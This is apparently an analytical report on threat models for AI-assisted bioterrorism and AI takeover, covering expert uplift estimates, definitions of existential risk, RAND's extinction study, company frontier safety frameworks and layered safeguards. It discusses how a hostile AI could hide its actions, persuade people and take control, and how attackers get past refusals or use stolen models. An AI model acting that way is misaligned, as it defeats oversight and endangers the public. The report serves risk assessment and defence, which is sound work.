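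They took five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team needed for each one. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons and answered again. The baseline without AI was 25%. Experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If every other step stayed the same, the latter increase would multiply the number of successful attacks by 1.6 to 2.6.

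That last range is wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. For the second-hardest task, the three experts in one group gave estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that real operations are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. As Murray and colleagues recognise, more puzzles wouldn't resolve this, because the groups agreed about the score but disagreed about what it meant. Written virology tests leave the same uncertainty about laboratory work. Murray and colleagues would prefer to measure the steps more directly, for example with trials of how much AI helps people.

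Only seven experts answered every question in the study's two-hour online workshop, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the exercise. Several participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a slower version of the procedure, in which experts estimate tens of parameters at five levels of AI capability. The extra time should make the estimates less hasty, but it can't supply the missing evidence about what the scores mean.

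### Whether to quantify terrorism at all

Critics of terrorism estimates have a strong case. We usually check forecasters by comparing many of their predictions with what happened, but there is no such record for epidemic terrorism. Suppose the true yearly chance of an attack is either 0.15% or 1.05%. Ten years without an attack would be 98.5% likely at the lower rate and 90% likely at the higher one, so that outcome would barely help us decide which rate was right. Righetti cites a similar point about predicting rare events, made by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

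Experts also disagree to a worrying extent. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. In a 2005 survey by the office of US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether or not an attack followed, that single outcome couldn't have shown that the estimate was wrong.

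A fixed value for R also leaves out a deliberate attacker's ability to adapt. The National Academies objected to event trees for the same reason. Even publishing an estimate could draw attention to a weapon that few people had considered.

The reply is that decisions already rely on estimates, even if nobody writes them down. A company deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards or hold it back is implicitly comparing the added harm with the cost of preventing it. Writing the estimate down, instead of just calling the risk "significant", lets other people see which part they disagree with. Someone who thinks hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic can object to R and still accept the rest of Righetti's model.

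The literature he reviews advises analysts to limit the damage from bad numbers by keeping models simple, drawing on experts who disagree, explaining the reasoning in words beside the figures, and updating when new evidence arrives. Some researchers recommend calling the results "semi-quantitative". His report follows most of this advice but still has a mislabelled parameter and an "expected" figure that isn't an average, so a reader should redo the arithmetic before relying on a result like this.

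How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and halve the harm that AI adds. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, it would be worth the money if AI added more than about 230 deaths a year. His estimate is 12,000, so the safeguard would be worth the money even if that estimate were 50 times too high. But if the safeguard cost $50 billion a year, AI would have to add about 11,400 deaths a year to justify it. That is close to his estimate, and his intervals are far too wide to show whether the true number is above or below that threshold.

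## Judging whether the outcome would be existential

Righetti's model ends with a death toll. The upper end of his 90% range for a single epidemic is 10 million deaths, about 0.1% of humanity. A threat model that stops there describes a global catastrophe. To call the outcome existential, the writer has to add the steps by which the survivors die out or never recover, and give a reason to believe each one.

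### From ten million deaths to extinction

Imagined attacks also usually fall far short of extinction. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, from the non-profit NTI, describes a fictional scenario in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a pandemic that kills 60 million people. NTI presented the scenario to senior leaders in February 2025. The table compares that toll with others, based on a world population of 8.2 billion.

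| Event or estimate | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central value for one epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.03% |
| Upper end of his range | 10 million | 0.12% |
| COVID-19, excess deaths to 2023 | 22.1 million | 0.3% |
| The NTI scenario | 60 million | 0.7% |
| Upper end of Righetti's range if AI also helps to discover new viruses | 100 million | 1.2% |
| Stauffer and colleagues' minimum for a global catastrophic risk | 820 million | 10% |
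| A disaster that one person in 10,000 survives | All but 820,000 | 99.99% |

Righetti's range runs from an outbreak somewhat worse than Ebola to one smaller than COVID-19, and he allows a 5% chance that the toll would exceed the range's upper end of ten million deaths. Most of the historical estimates he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, which drops to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical record implies.

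But 100 million deaths would still leave almost 99% of people alive. Projecting a death toll upwards also doesn't account for the fact that each further row of the table is harder to reach than the last, because the survivors are increasingly people who live far from others or have had time to protect themselves.

### What "existential" should cover

The number of extra steps depends on the definition of "existential". A RAND assessment that responds to a US law on global catastrophic risk uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also covers a collapse from which people never recover. A pandemic that left a million people farming by hand for the rest of human history would be existential under Ord's definition but not under the RAND assessment's.

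*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) strongly criticises the wider definition, which it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that he meant roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this.

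Ord leaves "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to reduce the risks first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to that potential without some idea of what it is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a collapse, but Cremer and Kemp ask why this should matter to someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, and that a few other futures might be almost as unpopular.

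Their criticism is strongest where the supposed catastrophe is only stagnation. It matters less for a pandemic that kills billions, which is terrible on almost any view, though people could still disagree about how much worse it would be if the damage were permanent. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of each. A threat model can do this by defining its endpoint in physical terms, such as "no humans alive" or "no agriculture anywhere for 10,000 years". Readers can then judge how likely the endpoint is without first agreeing on how bad it would be.

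This also guards against a common misquotation of Ord, who put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists keep reporting his figure as the chance of extinction.

### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's doubts

Ord's one in six includes about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI systems that don't share human goals. He gave natural pandemics only 1 in 10,000, and warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

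Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics depends on the premise that biotechnology will let someone do far worse than nature has. Humanity's past can't support an estimate that high. Our species has lasted roughly 3,000 centuries. With a risk of 1 in 30 in every century, its chance of lasting that long would have been practically zero, but with a risk of 1 in 10,000 it would have been about 74%. Our record of survival is slightly biased evidence, since only a species that survived can observe it.

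Lone attackers can't account for much of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate either. Righetti's model would give about one lone-wolf epidemic a century if AI systems crossed his two thresholds and nobody responded. For those epidemics to produce a 1 in 30 risk, about one in every 30 would have to end humanity's potential. But on a lognormal curve that fits his range, only about 1 in 2,000 would kill even 100 million people. Ord's estimate covers every kind of actor and a century of new technology, so most of the risk would have to come from states, larger groups or much more advanced tools. The estimate therefore gives little support to a lone-wolf threat model.

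In the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent critic of high estimates, discusses the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The claim that the risk is 300 times that of natural pandemics is extraordinary, and much of the support for it consists of expectations about future technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues in *Extinction of the Human Species* that any estimate is deeply uncertain, because extinction would take events that have either been very improbable in the past or are entirely unprecedented.

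Thorstad's principle assumes that the past is a good guide to what is ordinary. That is probably true for natural disease but less clearly true for weapons, since nuclear weapons were unprecedented until 1945. The principle is a good reason to reject a high estimate given without a mechanism, but it doesn't establish what the right estimate is.

Thorstad also argues that high estimates support less than people think. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the risk in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then:

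v(1 − r)/r

If every century has value v and carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of one in six, this is 5v. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 6v, a gain of v, and the gain is the same for any value of r. Preventing a catastrophe now is worth astronomically more only if the risk falls sharply in later centuries, an assumption Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. This assumption needs its own defence, which people who want the existential label because it implies overwhelming priority often leave out.

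### Whether everyone could die

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They considered whether such a system could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

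They judged that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but thought a major obstacle would be that some communities would isolate themselves once the danger was clear. They thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but a deliberate and far more extreme version could. In their view, none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and all would be immensely hard to carry out.

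The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost nothing about a future system is conclusive. The individual findings are more useful. According to The Sociable, the overall conclusion is that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it enough access and authority.

The argument from dispersal depends on enough people surviving together. Vermeer notes that a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if survival were random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never meet another. Whole communities that the disease never reached would still have families, farms and skills. The number of untouched communities is therefore better evidence of whether humanity would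 recover than the total number of survivors.

Some communities have protected themselves from past pandemics. In 1918, American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Many Pacific islands did the same against COVID-19. But these communities had warning and could still trade or receive help, so they are weaker evidence that a community could survive on its own supplies for years.

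RAND's team identified four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as its goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people after society began to collapse. The last requirement separates biological misuse from an AI takeover. A small human group depends on the same food, power and transport as everyone else, so it could not pursue the remaining survivors after a collapse. Its single release would have to kill everyone, whereas an AI system that no longer needed people could keep pursuing survivors indefinitely.

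### Whether the survivors would rebuild

A collapse could be permanent even if hundreds of thousands of people survived, but only if something blocked recovery for a very long time. If 800,000 survivors increased by 0.5% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 1,850 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 9,200 years. Either delay would be an appalling setback, but not a permanent one on the timescale of a species that has already existed for hundreds of thousands of years.

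Past pandemics suggest that recovery is the normal outcome. Europe's towns, courts and universities survived the Black Death, and its population eventually recovered. Disease also leaves tools, buildings and books intact. Survivors today would inherit far more knowledge than medieval Europeans had, although most would know much less about growing food.

This evidence has two weaknesses. No past pandemic destroyed every advanced society at once, so there was usually a functioning one elsewhere to trade with or learn from. Future survivors would also find less coal, oil and metal ore near the surface than the first industrial societies did, though they could salvage a lot of metal from the ruins. Both weaknesses are reasons to be less confident in Q, the probability that humanity avoids a permanent endpoint after a catastrophe, but neither shows that recovery would fail.

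The Americas after 1492 are the most worrying precedent. Epidemics, war, forced labour and displacement together killed a large majority of the population in many regions, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned. But the peoples survived, and the states disappeared largely because invaders took advantage of the epidemics and stayed. This is some evidence that disease can help to end a society permanently when a hostile power is ready to prevent its recovery, but much weaker evidence that disease could do this alone.

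### Several disasters at once

Cremer and Kemp argue that we should ask how much an event raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a particular state of the world, and by which pathways, rather than whether one hazard could kill everyone. Their reason is that hazards interact with each other and with weaknesses in society. For example, humanity might survive a pandemic on its own, but not one during a famine or a nuclear war.

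This argument works only if the disasters are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered pandemic and a major war each have a 1% chance of starting in a given year. If they are independent, both will start in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a pandemic raises the chance of war to 20%, both will start in the same year about once in 500 years. Even then, the combination has to prevent recovery, which is a separate claim.

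The influenza pandemic of 1918 coincided with the end of the First World War, and troop movements helped to spread it. Tens of millions of people died, and the war was the main reason that several empires fell, but the world's population was growing again within a few years. This counts against the idea that two simultaneous disasters are usually enough to cause an existential catastrophe. It is weak evidence about a nuclear war, because farming continued in most of the world in 1918.

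Cremer and Kemp conclude more broadly that we know too little to neatly separate catastrophic from existential risks. They are right that nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies. But if it were enough to say that a catastrophe "could cascade", nearly every disaster would count as existential. A writer who makes this argument should name the second disaster, explain why the first makes it more likely, and say what the two would do together that neither would do alone.

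### A hostile AI system with other means

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these risks, argues that RAND's team used the wrong threshold. The group says an AI system wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control, and that once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any period. It also asks why a system far more capable than people would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied.

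The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. About 1,150 people died, and a country of nine million surrendered. The same proportion of today's world population is about a million people, which is less than Righetti's central estimate for one epidemic.

However, COVID-19 killed more than 20 times that proportion, and nobody took over the world. The bombing of Rotterdam led to a surrender because an army was already in the country and could threaten more bombing. Deaths alone don't transfer power, because the attacker also has to make demands, show that it can do more harm, and be able to govern afterwards. The Dutch example is also weak evidence that a takeover would be permanent, since Allied armies freed the country within five years. But if the whole world lost control to an AI system, there would be no outside power to free it, which is the best reason to think the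 loss would last.

A commenter on the post objected that the group had moved the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques for causing extinction. I think both sides have a point, because RAND's work addresses whether a system could finish killing everyone, while the reply addresses whether it would have to do so first. RAND's researchers also thought the biological scenario would need capable robots in widespread use to do physical work, but the Observatory suggested that a system could hire or persuade people instead. Paying people might work before a collapse, but it would be much less plausible afterwards, when there would be little left to buy.

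The existential claim in this pathway depends on a permanent takeover, and a pandemic is only one possible means to it. The most important evidence is therefore about takeover, including whether AI systems seek power and whether people could regain control. Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which he gave a probability of 40%, bears more directly on this claim than any estimate of deaths from disease.

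### Grading severity and persistence

Instead of a single line between existential and other risks, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control over AI, in the same playbook that priced an imagined plague at up to $140 trillion:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion.
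- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering that people can still contain, though perhaps with difficulty and at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The degrees combine severity (how many people are affected and how badly) with persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The $1.4 billion figure is the threshold US agencies used for national-level events in 2011, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 described outcomes concretely enough to estimate their cost. Four of those ended in extinction and two in engineered pandemics.

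Separating severity from persistence is an improvement, because the existential label depends on persistence. But the researchers used one economic estimate for both, so their graph can't show a disaster that is severe but brief. They also plotted losses on a logarithmic scale that reaches 100 at $550 trillion. On that scale, the IMF's projected $13.8 trillion loss from COVID-19 would score 89, and the imagined plague would score 95 or 96. Both scores look close to extinction, although the world economy recovered from most of the COVID-19 loss.

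They acknowledge that economic impact is an imperfect measure and that they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature. Their study also leaves out gradual human disempowerment, so it gives little guidance on a future in which people survive but have no influence. The scale's two dimensions transfer well to misuse, but its category names don't, because the scale concerns AI systems beyond human control and a misused system may do exactly what its user asks.

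### A test for the label

To choose a label, a writer can ask where the description ends and what makes that ending permanent.

| Label | What the threat model has to show | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | A named permanent endpoint, the steps that lead to it after the mass deaths, and a reason why survivors could not reverse it | An AI system that no longer needs people causes a pandemic and then prevents the survivors from recovering |
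| Catastrophic | Millions of deaths or severe disruption of the world order, without a supported argument that the harm is permanent | A small group uses a model to cause an epidemic that kills ten million people |
| Contributory | A larger pathway, the step in it that becomes more likely, and roughly how much more likely | An epidemic leaves governments less able to resist a takeover |

The small group's epidemic is catastrophic in itself and may also contribute to a takeover, so its threat model can have two labels. The writer should estimate that contribution by comparing the takeover's chance of success with and without the epidemic. If the chance is 5% without the epidemic and 6% with it, the epidemic adds one percentage point when both the epidemic and the takeover attempt occur.

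The label "existential" describes only a pathway's outcome, so the writer should state the probability separately. A pathway with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction is existential but may deserve little attention, while one that is likely to kill ten million people deserves a great deal. The writer should also say whether the label follows Ord's definition or the narrower one.

Righetti's lone-wolf scenario is catastrophic but not existential on either definition, even if it killed 100 million people. It would count as existential if there were a well-supported reason why the other eight billion could never recover.

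## Using the pathway to set thresholds and safeguards

Company rules on biological risk apply near the start of the pathway, to what a model can do, because a developer has to decide about a release long before anyone could observe the outcome. The rules don't depend on whether that outcome would be existential. A threat model explains how the model's capabilities could lead to the outcome, which gives the developer a basis for a threshold other than alarm at a test score.

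### From a link to a rule

Turning a pathway into a rule takes four decisions:

1. Find the link that AI weakens, such as a novice's failure at practical work in the production stage.
2. State a capability that would weaken it, in terms of what people could then do.
3. Choose a test for that capability, and the result that counts as crossing the threshold.
4. Decide which safeguard must be in place after a model crosses it, and how well the safeguard has to work.

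Righetti's laboratory threshold covers the first three decisions. The link is practical skill, the capability is helping science graduates finish the work, and the test is a trial in which the share who finish rises from 1% to 11%. The fourth decision can start from the same numbers. Suppose a safeguard keeps nine out of ten graduates from getting the model's help. The share who finish would then be 2% (1% plus a tenth of the 10-point rise), still twice the rate without AI. To hold the share to 1.5%, the safeguard would have to keep 95% of graduates from getting help.

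A trial takes too long to run before every release, so companies rely on quicker tests with a cut-off score. Refusals can lower that score even when the model knows the answers. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it is the same trained model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and differs only in what it refuses and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right. Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right, scoring 15 points lower because it refused more questions.

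OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of its "High" capability level. The method probably overstates the model's capability, since the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. Overstating capability is safer than understating it in such a test, because someone who gets past the refusals can use the knowledge behind them.

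The safeguard attached to this result is vetted access. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations. They must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, restrict who uses the model, and have qualified people review its results before they inform experiments. Vetting provides some of the protection that refusals provide for Astra.

### How company rules treat biology

Companies revise these rules often, so any comparison needs dates. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. However, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced it by December. Anthropic's latest *Responsible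 Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the company's fifth version that year. Meta's current framework dates from April 2026. The entry for Google DeepMind describes the version that outside reviewers assessed in 2025.

| Developer | Biological threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: it enables experts to create new ones, or does the whole job without people | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too |
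| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training. CB-2: the model can replace scarce experts in work on novel weapons | CB-1: filters, vetted exemptions, monitoring and security. CB-2: protections at least as strong, over more uses |
| Google DeepMind | One critical level for misuse, linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A recommended level of security, and safeguards that the company "may" use |
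| Meta | The model could substantially contribute to a scenario that ends in a named catastrophic outcome | Safeguards that bring the rating down to moderate or lower |

Meta starts from the outcome at the end of the pathway and works back to capabilities, while OpenAI and Anthropic start from what the model does for a type of actor. Meta's approach makes the outcome harder to forget, but a test is easier to choose with the other approach because the threshold already specifies which type of people to test.

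OpenAI and Anthropic also compare models against a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date avoids the problem with Meta's earlier "uniquely enable" test.

Anthropic already treats several of its models as having passed CB-1, so its hardest decisions now concern CB-2. A model passes CB-2 if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon must also be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

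In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although its system card (the safety document published with a model) acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two statements are compatible because helping a team is different from replacing the specialist it lacks. But the decision shows a weakness in the threshold, since a model that made existing specialists twice as productive would raise the risk on this pathway and might never reach CB-2.

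MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises the evidence behind Anthropic's September assessment of Mythos 5.1. It points out that the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May, and urges Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run larger studies with people and have others assess the risk independently. Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition for novel weapons among the changes since February, so two models can receive the same verdict under different definitions.

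Crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to reducing the risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. For novel weapons, it recommends that all developers show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could well be true of a single company with close rivals, but if every company reasons this way, none of them meets the standard. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, to approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead.

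### What the laws require

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a threat model. A developer that signs it agrees to write scenarios, model pathways, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. Developers that don't sign still have duties under the AI Act and must show compliance in another way.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they reduce the risk. It doesn't prescribe a form for the scenarios. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act requires a similar published framework, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

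The laws and companies set very different levels of harm:

| Source | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in the bill passed in 2025; later amendments moved the law closer to California's |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no figure |
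| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems"; for CB-2, harm on the scale of COVID-19 |

An attack could be catastrophic under Californian law without coming near a global catastrophe, let alone an existential one. COVID-19's 22.1 million excess deaths are more than 400,000 times the law's minimum. A writer who cites a legal definition should therefore include its number. California's definition also requires a single incident, so it excludes the kind of slow decline that Kulveit and Douglas describe.

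The same statute names a capability (expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon) and an outcome, but leaves the developer to specify the steps between them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to these laws, says that the company develops risk scenarios and threat models to show how such risks might materialise. This statement commits OpenAI to the analysis but doesn't report its findings.

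### How the frameworks scored

The 2025 evaluation of company frameworks by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, tests how much of this work is public. Its reviewers scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

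On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. The reviewers' main complaint was that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. xAI's five-step description of a biological or chemical attack was the only example they found of a company setting out a risk model in its framework. No company gave probabilities or severities for its scenarios.

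The reviewers also looked for pairs of measurable limits, one for the risk and one for the safeguard. For example, they suggest that a company could require attempts to get round its safeguards to succeed less than 1% of the time. No company set such a limit or adequately showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below the level it was willing to accept. Showing this would take the same calculation as above, where the success rate doubled even with a 90% effective safeguard.

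A published pathway doesn't guarantee good protection. In SaferAI's ratings, xAI came second on risk modelling but last on treating risks, with 5%. The ratings are based on published documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score suggests. SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

Some of the scores are out of date. The reviewers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company now promises regular risk reports that specify its threat models and the risk remaining after safeguards. The contents list of its February 2026 report includes a separate chapter on novel weapons, with sections on the threat model, the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the overall risk. That answers part of the complaint, though what readers can learn still depends on how much Anthropic leaves out of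 the public version.

### Checking a threat model that nobody can publish

Companies have a good reason to leave some details out of their reports, because a detailed account of how an attacker could get past each obstacle is partly a plan for doing so. Anthropic's grounds for redacting its reports include public safety, legal duties, personal privacy and the protection of trade secrets. Only public safety is specific to dangerous subjects like biology, so a company that withholds something should say which reason applies. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.

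Much of a threat model can be public without helping attackers. Readers can check its logic if they know the type of actor, the stage, the capability, the kind of test, the comparison and the assumed effect of each safeguard. Evidence about particular obstacles is most of what has to stay private, and outsiders can check it under a confidentiality agreement.

METR (2026) set a precedent under another threat model when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that deals with automated AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version, as well as Anthropic's internal review of the report and some of Anthropic's monitoring results. METR then published its opinion and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A biological review could work the same way, but the reviewers would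 need biosecurity expertise and the material would need stricter handling.

Anthropic's policy sets out most of what such a review needs. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they see nearly everything, and they comment publicly within 30 days. They judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements. They can't reveal confidential material but are otherwise free to publish criticism. This is an advance, since all 12 companies in the SaferAI evaluation scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings.

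The weakness is in what triggers a review. Anthropic must commission one when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines in terms of automating AI research. A model could therefore cross CB-2, and its report could have every important biological detail redacted, without triggering a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time.

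Companies that sign the EU Code also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, including parts the public can't see. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can anonymously flag breaches of the policy. Employees know the company's systems well but depend on it for their salaries, so they can complement outside reviewers but not replace them.

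### Matching safeguards to links

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards against biological misuse by whether they act in the model, in the system around it, or in society. Placing the safeguards along the pathway shows which ones act on the same step.

| Link | Safeguard | Who provides it | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Police and intelligence work | Governments | Many people give no warning |
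| Planning | Refusals, filters and monitoring of use | AI developers | They also block legitimate research |
| Planning and production | Vetted access to the most capable version | AI developers | Honest users may struggle to prove who they are |
| Acquisition | Screening of synthesis orders and customers | Suppliers, governments | Delay and expense for ordinary laboratories |
| Production | Staff vetting, oversight of automated laboratories | Laboratories, regulators | Rules tend to lag behind the technology |
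| Spread after a release | Early detection, protective equipment, vaccines, hospital capacity | Health services | They reduce the harm but don't prevent the release |

Refusals leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead try to remove it, for example by filtering the training data, but the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, and a model may work out some of what is missing from what remains. Filters on requests can also hinder useful work if they block too much. Constantin's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, but still barred fields such as virology. The change is reasonable if the remaining blocks cover the requests that matter in the threat model, which can't be judged from the number of blocks alone.

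Screening and public health measures don't depend on which model an attacker used, or whether they used one. AI companies can support these measures too. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that helps trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

### When safeguards fail together

Developers often describe their protection as layered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls it "defense in depth" and lists isolated test environments, monitoring and safeguards that block misuse. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. For example, if refusals, a filter and account monitoring each miss 20% of dangerous attempts and fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of attempts would get past all three.

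Now suppose that one attempt in ten uses a stolen copy of the model with none of these protections. All three safeguards miss every one of those attempts. Each still misses 20% overall if it misses one in nine of the rest. The share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

That is almost 13 times the first answer, although each safeguard tested alone gives the same result as before. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, because the stolen copies would avoid it too, so the total could not fall below 10%. A check outside the model that stopped half of all attempts, whichever copy the attacker used, would bring the total down to about 5%.

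Safeguards can also fail together for reasons other than theft. Filters built from the same examples can have the same blind spot, and a skilled attacker may be better than average at getting past all of them. The developer can also make a mistake. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and the company presumably knows more about them, so the added risk may have been small, but anyone who counted the filters as working for those conversations would have been wrong.

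Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates can also be too pessimistic if a developer designs one safeguard to catch what another misses. Developers can find out how the safeguards interact by testing them together as well as separately, and by asking which single event would disable more than one of them.

### A checklist for judging a threat model

These questions apply to a company's risk report, a research paper or a news story. Missing details don't prove a threat model wrong, but a reader who has to fill them in is no longer judging the threat model as written.

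1. Who acts, and with what training and resources?
2. What does the AI system add, and compared with what? Look for a fixed date if the comparison includes other AI models.
3. Could each step fail even if the earlier ones succeed? If two steps always succeed or fail together, they should count as one.
4. What evidence supports each step, and does it measure what a model knows or what a person can do with its help?
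5. Are the probabilities conditional on the earlier steps?
6. Does the estimate describe the model with its safeguards or without them? Check that the safeguards were switched on for the users in question.
7. What could disable several safeguards at once? If nobody has asked, treat a very low combined failure rate as a guess.
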